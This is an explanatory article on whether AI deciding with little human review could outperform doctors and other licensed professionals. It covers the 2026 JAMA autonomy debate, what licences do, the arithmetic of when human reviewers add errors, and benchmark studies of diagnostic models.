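# Could AI with Little Human Oversight Outperform Licensed Professionals in High-Stakes Decisions?

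## What is being compared, and what a professional licence does

Doctors, lawyers, judges and other professionals make decisions about individual people, who can lose their health, liberty, livelihood or life if the decision is wrong. States mostly reserve these decisions for licensed professionals, whom the state or a chartered body has authorised after training and examination, and can discipline. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, now do parts of this work well enough to raise the question of whether an AI that decides with little or no human review could do better than the professional. Medicine has the most evidence on this question and the most active dispute about it.

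The dispute intensified in August 2026, when the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla (2026) argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the diagnoses that could explain it, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. More contentiously, they argued that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who steps in to correct it will probably make care worse. They base this claim on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They also expect the gap to widen, because models improve quickly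 while doctors who rely on them may lose skill.

The thesis is therefore partly a claim about the present and partly a forecast. The article concluded that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the four writers acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from simulated encounters, that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, and that no robot can yet perform surgery or deliver a baby on its own. Three weeks later, Emanuel and Baker-Butler gave a follow-up piece a more modest title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

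Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care provider, and his father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The other two are Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Baker-Butler, a research fellow there. *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla disclosed an investment in his son's primary-care start-up, where doctors supervise AI assistants, the hybrid model that the *JAMA* article predicts will lose. The oncologist Vinay Prasad considered the conflict of interest real but ordinary, because he thinks most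 *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The physicians' associations on the other side also have an interest, since their members' work is at stake.

### The first replies

The same week, the American Medical Association (AMA) published its own account of the doctor's future, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It accepts that tasks will change and says the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Physicians would keep clinical judgment, the relationship with the patient, and accountability. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in comments to Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room, and doubted that "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine. *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), the Chinese outlet IT之家's summary of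 a *Wired* report, says Whyte also objected that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the article's conclusions. Better trials could settle his complaint about the evidence, but not his claim that medicine is an art.

Two years earlier, the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, had said that AI should not replace physician decision-making (ACP, 2024). In an ethics paper two weeks after the *JAMA* article, ACP (2026) again called for AI to "augment clinical decision-making" in ways that preserve physician judgment.

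Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is a critic who accepts much of the thesis. He agrees that, given "a curated set of facts", AI will often beat humans at diagnosis and management, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he also grants that AI will eventually learn to extract an accurate picture from a messy real case. He disagrees about everything else a physician brings to the encounter. He compares physicians to a hotel doorman, whose other work the hotel notices only after replacing him with an automatic door.

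Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied, in a response that Wachter printed in full, that keeping doormen does not kill anyone, whereas doctors make many deadly mistakes. This reply is fair only if involving a doctor lowers accuracy in ordinary care, which is the point in dispute. Wachter also cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much worse when laypeople described the case than when researchers supplied a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered that those laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient who had the worst headache of their life would have told the AI so.

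### Three arrangements and four levels of oversight

A prescription renewal illustrates the different things people are comparing. A 60-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years, and her tablets run out on Friday. Someone has to decide whether to renew the same dose, change it, or wait until she has a blood test. The test matters because lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the kidneys are failing.

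In the professional-alone case, a patient's physician reads the chart and decides whether to renew a prescription. In the professional-with-AI case, an AI reads the chart and suggests a renewal, which the physician then signs, edits or rejects. In the AI-alone case, the AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a physician approving it first, though the amount of checking afterwards can vary considerably.

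| Level of oversight | What happens to the renewal | What the check can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | A physician signs before the pharmacy receives it | The decision itself |
| Review after the fact | She collects the tablets on Friday; a physician reads the file on Monday | Any harm that takes longer than a weekend |
| Review of a sample | A physician reads one file in twenty | Mostly the AI's later decisions |
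| No routine review | Nobody looks unless someone raises a problem | Whatever a patient or pharmacist happens to notice |

If a professional approves every case, the arrangement counts as a professional with AI. The other three rows are all versions of AI alone, but they differ greatly. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a year and gets 1 in 100 wrong. A physician who reads one file in twenty will find about 5 of the 100 errors. That does almost nothing to protect patients, but it gives a decent estimate of the error rate. Finding 5 errors in 500 files puts the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 2.3%, which is precise enough to show whether the system has gone badly wrong.

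Escalation, where the AI passes a case to a human instead of deciding it, also complicates the comparison. A cautious system might escalate whenever the last kidney test is more than a year old. If it escalates the hardest fifth of its cases, its accuracy on the rest will look very high, so a fair comparison has to judge the physicians on the same easier four fifths.

Emanuel and colleagues write of humans "in (or on) the loop", which covers both the physician who signs off on every decision and the one who watches and can step in. Their argument applies most strongly to the first, because a physician who reads one file in twenty has few chances to overrule a good decision.

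Augmentation is the use of AI to help a professional who stays in charge. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains that the association's governing house prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress a design that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. Substitution is the use of AI in place of a professional for a whole decision, which is much less than a whole job. An AI that renews a lisinopril prescription on its own has replaced the physician for that renewal, but the physician may still see a patient with chest pain that afternoon.

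In meta-analyses, "human augmentation" has a narrower, numerical meaning, which is that a human working with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy is a stronger result, in which the pair also does better than the AI alone. If physicians get 92 renewals in 100 right, the AI gets 97, and physicians who see the AI's suggestion get 95, these invented figures show augmentation but not synergy. From the same figures, the AMA could truthfully report that AI improved the doctors' accuracy, and Emanuel could truthfully report that accuracy fell when doctors were added to the AI.

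### Better than whom, and at what

Whether AI outperforms professionals depends on which professionals it is compared with and the conditions they work under. In one of the studies behind the *JAMA* article, according to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of 302 cases. Those physicians were ordinary internists, and in practice some of the patients would have been referred to a specialist. In another study, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few physicians do in practice.

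Beating the average professional is the right test for a health system deciding how to handle a million renewals, since that is the care its patients get on average, but not for someone who can choose a leading hypertension specialist. The phrase "best medical care" in the *JAMA* title seems to mean something closer to that specialist's care. How well the average professional performs is also poorly known. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors miss diagnoses at a high rate, "but we don't know exactly how high", and gave this as a reason to run the comparisons.

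The comparison is different for a patient who cannot see a doctor. If the woman with the lisinopril cannot get an appointment for five weeks, the alternative to the AI is five weeks without tablets, and an AI somewhat worse than an average physician may still do her good. Wachter considers such patients more often than his opponents suggest. Emanuel and colleagues quote his book as ranking AI-only care as medicine's "economy class", beneath AI-aided physicians. On the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs in March 2026, he compared it to coach on an airplane, safe and generally effective if impersonal, and pointed out that people without good insurance often cannot see a primary care doctor and end up in the emergency room. For them, AI-only care would be an improvement. But evidence that AI alone is better than the care these patients get now should not count as evidence that it is the best care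 available.

The comparison depends as much on what is measured as on whom the AI is compared with. A process measure records how well someone carried out the steps, such as whether the AI checked the kidney test and whether the dose followed the guideline. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient, such as a stroke or a hospital stay for high potassium. The physician Sumant Ranji applied this distinction to the *JAMA* thesis in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Health researchers traditionally use Avedis Donabedian's scheme, which assesses quality by structures, processes and outcomes, and decades of quality improvement have shown them that better processes often fail to produce better outcomes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM-based support system improved the documentation of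 diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

At least four of the five tasks in the *JAMA* thesis are processes rather than outcomes, and "guideline-concordant" prescribing is a process by definition. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to a study of 461 real visits in which the AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who could see the AI's advice. That answers the objection that AI does better only on tidy cases, but even with real patients, the study compared recommendations rather than outcomes. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, concluded that the superiority of AI "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Outcome evidence is scarce partly because it is slow and expensive to collect. Strokes are rare enough that a trial of lisinopril renewals would need thousands of patients and several years.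 Emanuel also blames the absence of rules covering regulation, liability and payment, without which hospitals can hardly try using AI this way.

### What a licence does

Even if evidence showed that an AI renewed prescriptions more accurately than physicians do, the AI would still have no licence. How much that matters depends on what licences are for. They serve at least four functions, and an accuracy score is much more relevant to some than to others.

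The most familiar function of a licence is to certify competence. Patients cannot easily judge whether a physician is competent, so the state vouches for anyone who has completed the training and passed the examinations. Test scores could largely serve this purpose for an AI, and perhaps serve it better. A medical board examines physicians but does not routinely count their mistakes afterwards, whereas an auditor could check every prescription renewal an AI has ever issued. But a score applies only to the software version, task and type of patient tested, while a physician's licence rests on the looser assumption that someone who has mastered the syllabus will cope with cases outside it.

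A licence also limits which acts a professional may perform, known in law as a scope of practice. A pharmacist, for example, may dispense lisinopril but usually may not decide to start a patient on it. A high score gives legislators a reason to change these limits, and some people have proposed licences for AI systems, but the score does not itself permit an AI to act. The AMA wants to keep the current limits. It published *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and in a press release it distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. Its position may be flexible, however. In October, Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reported on a new AMA framework that, according to the headline, could give an AI clinical authority if evidence supported it.

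A licence also identifies someone who answers for errors. If the renewal puts the woman in hospital, she can sue the physician who signed it or complain to the board that issued the licence. In the courts, by contrast, the usual remedy for a judge's mistake is an appeal, and the judge does not pay damages. Wachter told Tradeoffs that without a doctor's signature "we don't know who to sue", and nobody quite knows how to bill either. The arrangement can be hard on the physician. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he relays a worry from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, who asks whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop when the AI has been right twenty times in a row and the doctor is left "holding the bag" on the twenty-first.

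Accuracy cannot replace this function. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time still gets 10 of 10,000 renewals wrong, and somebody needs to answer to those ten patients. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarizes an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI cannot take on the responsibilities of accepting risk and owning outcomes, however accurate it becomes. That seems right, but the answerable party need not be a physician who approves each case, since a legislature could make the hospital or the developer answer instead. The AMA's appeal to accountability is a good argument for having a responsible party, but it does not by itself show that a doctor must sign every renewal.

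Finally, licensing restricts supply, whether or not anyone intends it to. Every prescription renewal needs a signature, and only a limited number of people may sign. Wachter told Tradeoffs that doctors are harder to replace than they look, partly because they "have pretty good lobbies". The usual defence is that licensing ensures prescribers are competent, even though it leaves fewer of them. An accurate AI weakens that defence for the tasks it does well, because software can handle the ten-thousandth renewal as readily as the first. The immediate problem for the woman who cannot get an appointment for five weeks is the shortage of people who can sign, and an AI could relieve it without being better than a doctor.

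## When a human reviewer removes errors and when one adds them

The idea that an expert's corrections can make a good procedure worse long predates generative AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making forecasts from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgment. In the statistical method, a formula or table gives the same result for the same facts, no matter who applies it. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one of them, after a later critic showed that the only result favoring the clinicians rested on inflated statistics.

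Some of these formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 Illinois parolees had. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors forecast freshman grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

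In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a larger test, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and most of the others were close to ties. An earlier report on the same project by Grove and Meehl counted eight studies that clearly favoured the clinicians. The eight had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and never had less.

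These results concern who should decide alone. Grove and Meehl dismissed the suggestion of using both methods, because when a dental school's equation and committee disagree about an applicant, the school cannot both admit and reject that person. But the school could follow the equation unless the committee had an unusually good reason to overrule it. A reviewer is supposed to work this way, and Meehl himself made the best argument for it.

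Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he broke his leg this morning, we would abandon the formula's prediction. A broken leg is too rare to be included in the formula, but anyone can verify it, and it nearly settles the question. In the prescription example, the woman on lisinopril might tell her physician that she has been vomiting for three days. Her chart doesn't show this, and it makes the drug risky for her kidneys. Her vomiting is a broken-leg fact, but a physician's vague feeling that the dose is wrong is not.

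### The arithmetic of review

Let the AI get a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and spoils a share w of the right ones by replacing them with something wrong. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

where e(1 − c) is the AI's errors that the reviewer missed and w(1 − e) is the errors that the reviewer introduced. Review lowers the error rate only if c·e is greater than w·(1 − e).

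Take an invented reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors and spoils only 3% of its correct decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on how good the AI already is:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |

At e = 10%, the reviewer cuts the error rate to 8.7%. At e = 2%, the same reviewer, performing equally well, doubles it to about 4.1%, because there are now 49 correct decisions to wrongly change for every wrong one to catch. The reviewer breaks even at e = w/(c + w), or about 7%.

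Put another way, the reviewer reduces errors only if c/w exceeds (1 − e)/e. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. This reviewer's ratio is about 13, which is too low for that AI but high enough for one that errs 10% of the time, where the ratio only has to exceed 9.

The reviewer may well not notice that they are adding more errors than they remove. At e = 2%, 374 overrides change whether a decision is right, and 294 of those make it wrong. But a physician will remember stopping a dangerous renewal, and will usually never find out that a renewal they held up was good.

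The calculation so far treats every error as equally harmful. If a corrected error is k times as harmful as an introduced one, review is worth having when k·c·e is greater than w·(1 − e). At e = 2% and k = 5, the reviewer prevents 400 units of harm and adds 294, so review is worth having again. At that error rate, the same is true for any k above about 3.7. A k that high seems plausible for prescription renewals if the reviewer typically catches a renewal for a patient with failing kidneys and typically introduces an unnecessary wait for a blood test. But introduced errors can also be the more harmful kind, as when a physician approves renewals that the AI had rightly held back.

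Review also takes time, so even a reviewer who catches every error may not be worth using. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checks another's drafts against companies' financial statements. In the instructions, each lookup counts as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 600 minutes times the chance of an error. It saves time overall only when that chance is above 4.5%. Errors in high-stakes decisions usually do much more harm than the loss of ten hours, which lowers the threshold. If each error counted as 1,000 hours, the threshold would be 0.045%.

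### What moves the two rates

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to c, because c depends only on the cases that the AI got wrong. A physician who is right 92% of the time overall may be right far less often on those cases, particularly if the same cases are hard for both the physician and the AI. Having information that the AI didn't have helps a reviewer get them right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor and an AI that each draw on part of a common pool of clues. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. In one example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one makes the disease only 6.5% likely, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. If both flag the same patient and their evidence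 is independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

But suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and in their model it can make a doctor perform worse with AI than without it, even though the AI's information is good.

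Reviewers can also trust the AI too little or too much. Algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it does better than one's own judgment, especially after seeing it make a mistake. It mostly raises w. Automation bias, which Skitka and colleagues described in 1999, is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without adequate checking. It lowers c, but it also lowers w, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation never overturns a correct one.

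People can underuse an AI without distrusting it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid laypeople to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. When that estimate was far from 50%, participants would have done better to copy it. They didn't mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that eliminating this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' tendency to give the AI too little weight would add only 0.1. An earlier experiment found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is might therefore help radiologists but do very little for laypeople.

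*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the opposite failure on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only about 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. Only 28.9% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the question right.

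*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a model in which a more accurate AI gives its human overseer less reason to pay attention, and recruiters who worked with a better AI did spend less time on each résumé. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 50%, although their own judgments were only slightly worse. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins) asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep, and by the arithmetic above it sometimes is. There is little reason to pay a physician to approve everything, but a reviewer who does so has c = 0 and w = 0 and leaves the AI's error rate unchanged, which is better than an alert reviewer who raises it from 2% to 4.1%.

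Staying alert becomes harder as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately, which implies that c falls as e falls. Higher pay only partly solves this. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. This is because, with a 2% error rate, someone who approves every file unread is right 98% of the time. Even well-paid reviewers get tired and have limited time, and AI may add to their load. In one example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

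Practice might improve both rates, if reviewers find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 experiments that paired people with AI and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Reported results from the pairing tended to be better in the experiments with feedback, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else fixed. Feedback is also hard to provide in medicine, since a stroke that a better prescription would have prevented may come years later.

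### Three ways to use a reviewer

A reviewer who checks every case can wrongly overturn any of the AI's correct decisions. Reviewing only the cases that the AI escalates reduces this risk. Suppose the AI with the 2% error rate escalates 1,000 of its 10,000 cases, including 120 of the 200 it would have got wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors (c) and spoils 3% of its correct decisions (w) would fix 48 of the 120 and spoil 26 of the other 880. Errors would fall from 200 to 178, whereas reviewing every case raised them to 414, and the reviewer would read a tenth as many files. This optimistically assumes that the reviewer does as well on the hard cases as on the rest.

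Escalation works well only if the AI tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. The other 80 errors in this example never reach a human. Broken legs are especially likely to be among them, because a formula with no information about the leg still gives 90%, and nothing marks the case as unusual. An AI that renews the woman's lisinopril will not escalate her case because of vomiting it has no record of. It has to ask her, or she needs an easy way to tell someone.

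A third design is statistical pooling. The physician records a judgment before seeing the AI's, and a formula combines the two, weighting each by its past accuracy. Berger and colleagues regard synergy as well documented when independent human and AI judgments are combined this way, whereas the record is mixed when people interact with the AI's output. Grove and Meehl describe an early version, a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, some of them highly speculative. The items, added up with fixed weights, correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff, judging as a group, predicted 52%. The psychiatrists evidently made useful observations but combined them poorly.

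Agarwal and colleagues compared all three designs on the same task. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. People who decided every case were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's estimate and 72.3% with it. When the AI decided the clear cases and people decided those where its estimate lay between 33% and 69%, accuracy rose to 74.9%. Hiding the estimate from those people made almost no difference, at 74.7%. The researchers later calculated that a statistical combination of the human and AI judgments would have been right 75.3% of the time.

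Pooling therefore performed slightly better, but it saves no labour because it needs a full human judgment on every case. It also needs records of how past cases turned out, and a physician who knows that a formula will discount her opinion may start to exaggerate it. Escalation achieved nearly all of the benefit with far less human work, at least on this task, where the stakes were low and the reviewers were not professionals.

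### Does a better AI always make review harmful?

Emanuel and colleagues expect a physician's corrections to do more harm as AI improves. This follows if c and w stay fixed and w is above zero, because the error rate of a good enough AI will be below the break-even point. Amin and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which AI alone eventually does best if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it equally badly. When overlap is low, the pair does best for a long stretch before that happens. When overlap is high, the best arrangement goes straight from the human alone to the AI alone. An ideal reviewer who sees the AI's advice, however, always does at least as well as either the human or the AI alone.

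Agarwal and colleagues, in a 2026 revision, estimated what would happen to their fact-checkers if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, replaced the GPT-4o model from the original experiment:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Human decides every case with AI | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI escalates uncertain cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to humans | 45.5% | 13.9% |

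Letting people make every decision was slightly better than leaving them out with the weaker model, but 3.4 points worse with the stronger one, which is the pattern Emanuel and colleagues predict. Escalation still helped, but so little that an organisation might reasonably choose not to use it.

The figures for the newer model are predictions that assume people would respond to a given AI estimate just as the participants did in 2024. The theoretical result depends on the same assumption that the way people use AI does not change. This may be reasonable for laypeople on a website, but professionals who work with a system for years could learn to leave its estimates unchanged more often, and then w would fall along with e.

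For the reviewer with c = 40%, w would have to fall below about 0.8% for review to help at e = 2%. That would be hard for someone who rethinks every case, but a stricter rule might achieve it. Suppose she may override the AI only because of a verifiable fact it did not have, such as the three days of vomiting. She might then catch only 10% of the errors and spoil one correct decision in 1,000. At e = 2%, review would lower the error rate to about 1.9%, and it would break even at an AI error rate of about 1%. She would catch a quarter as many errors as before but be much more useful, because she would spoil far fewer correct decisions. If the AI's error rate were below 1%, her review would help only if the errors she removed were sufficiently more harmful than those she added.

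So a better AI makes review harmful only if reviewers keep overturning too many correct decisions relative to the errors they catch, and the errors they catch are not much worse than the ones they introduce. It is hard to find out whether a particular hospital meets those conditions, and it gets harder as the AI improves. At e = 2%, 1,000 reviewed cases contain only about 20 errors, so if the observed c is 40%, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. The hospital also has to know which decisions were wrong, which can be hard to establish. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes by hand, 12 involved an incorrect or ambiguous answer key.

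## Tests on prepared cases: AI alone against doctors, lawyers and judges

Any calculation about human review starts with the AI's own error rate. The easiest way to measure that rate is to give the AI and professionals the same old cases with known answers. These tests supply most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors, and nearly all of the evidence about lawyers and judges. They put nobody at risk and can cover hundreds of cases. But they leave out much of what professionals do, and some of these omissions favour the AI while others favour the professionals.

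### Six experiments in *Science*

The best-known medical test is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April. Brodeur's team ran five experiments on written cases and a sixth on the records of real emergency patients. They used OpenAI's o1-preview for the written cases and the full o1 model for the emergency patients. OpenAI had released these models in September and December 2024, well over a year before the paper came out. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published version dropped "superhuman".

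One experiment used 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a hospital presents a patient who is hard to diagnose and an expert reasons towards the answer. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Since the cases are published, the model might have memorised some of them. Its list included the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases published after its training data ended and 79.8% of earlier ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the percentages imply only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out some memorisation.

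The most quoted result comes from five cases about management, meaning what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians who had their usual references and the internet. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and physicians 74%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model also got perfect marks for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 write-ups, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. On the same cases, however, it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

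For the sixth experiment, the researchers picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each gave a second opinion from the written record as it stood at three points in the visit. Two other attending physicians graded the answers, and could almost never tell which came from the AI. The figures show how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

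| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model beat the better physician by nine patients out of 76 at triage and by two at admission. The lead may have narrowed because AI's advantage is greatest when information is scarce. Another possible reason is that by admission the record probably included the conclusions of doctors who had examined the patient, which would help any reader.

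This is the strongest of the six experiments, because the physicians and the model saw the same records and the graders were blinded, but it covers only two physicians at one hospital. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release. The task was to offer a second opinion, and nobody had to act on it. Brodeur and colleagues similarly write that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that a correct diagnosis is only part of that.

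### The trouble with long lists

The 89% against 34% result is much weaker evidence than the emergency-room result. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a post by the blogger allenlimd, looked at how the graders awarded points. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, and so did asking whether the patient had enough to eat. A model that lists everything will therefore get most of the points, while a physician who names only the four tests she would order cannot.

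In one of the journal puzzles, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. Brodeur himself said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary testing that could do more harm than good, according to *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026).

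Long lists can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's older GPT-4 isn't known for short answers either, and it scored only 42% on the same five management cases. Something other than length must account for much of the 47-point difference between the two models. The physicians' 34% came from an earlier trial with different graders, so the size of the gap between physicians and AI is still unknown.

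### MIRA and its referees

Managing an emergency visit takes more than making a good diagnosis on paper. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that handles a case from the first question to hospital admission inside a sealed-off copy of a hospital's record software. MIRA chats with a simulated patient, a second AI that answers only from the history in a real patient's file. MIRA orders blood tests and scans and receives that patient's actual results. Then it names a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and schedules operations. It runs on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

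The cases came from 574 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Physicians worked through 311 of them in the same simulator. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of those cases correctly, and four board-certified physicians diagnosed 78.1% correctly. A second group of four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and two board-certified physicians got 71.1% right. The widest gap was in pancreatitis, where MIRA got 95.2% right and the board-certified group 78.6%.

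*Nature* also published the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them. The file is unusually informative about how much such a result depends on details of the set-up.

In the first version, the only human comparators were the group with four residents. Two referees called this unrepresentative, and a third questioned the residents' qualifications. Ferber and colleagues replied that junior doctors do most of the work in German emergency departments, but recruited the four board-certified physicians and ran everything again. Changing the comparators while keeping the same AI cut MIRA's lead by about two fifths, from 16.7 points to 9.7.

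The first version also reported that MIRA had matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking at home, compared with 5.1% for the physicians. A referee pointed out that many physicians had written "continue home meds", as doctors commonly do, and that the scoring counted this as zero matches. Ferber and colleagues first changed the scoring to give credit for the phrase. After another round of criticism, they moved the comparison out of the main text and conceded that it measured complete documentation rather than clinical skill.

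Other objections concerned the grading and the patients. AI graders built on GPT-4o had scored several of the measures, so the grader and the system being graded came from the same model family. In response, a board-certified physician rechecked samples of the grading, agreed with nearly all of it, and found no bias towards MIRA or the physicians. One referee complained that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a tidy account that a doctor had written afterwards. The researchers checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis. They also argued that any tidiness helped the physicians as much as it helped MIRA.

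That last argument is only partly convincing. If experienced doctors are particularly good at taking a history from patients who are frightened, confused or in pain, a simulator with lucid patients leaves out the part of the job where they would do best. The referee eventually accepted that only a trial with real patients could settle the matter.

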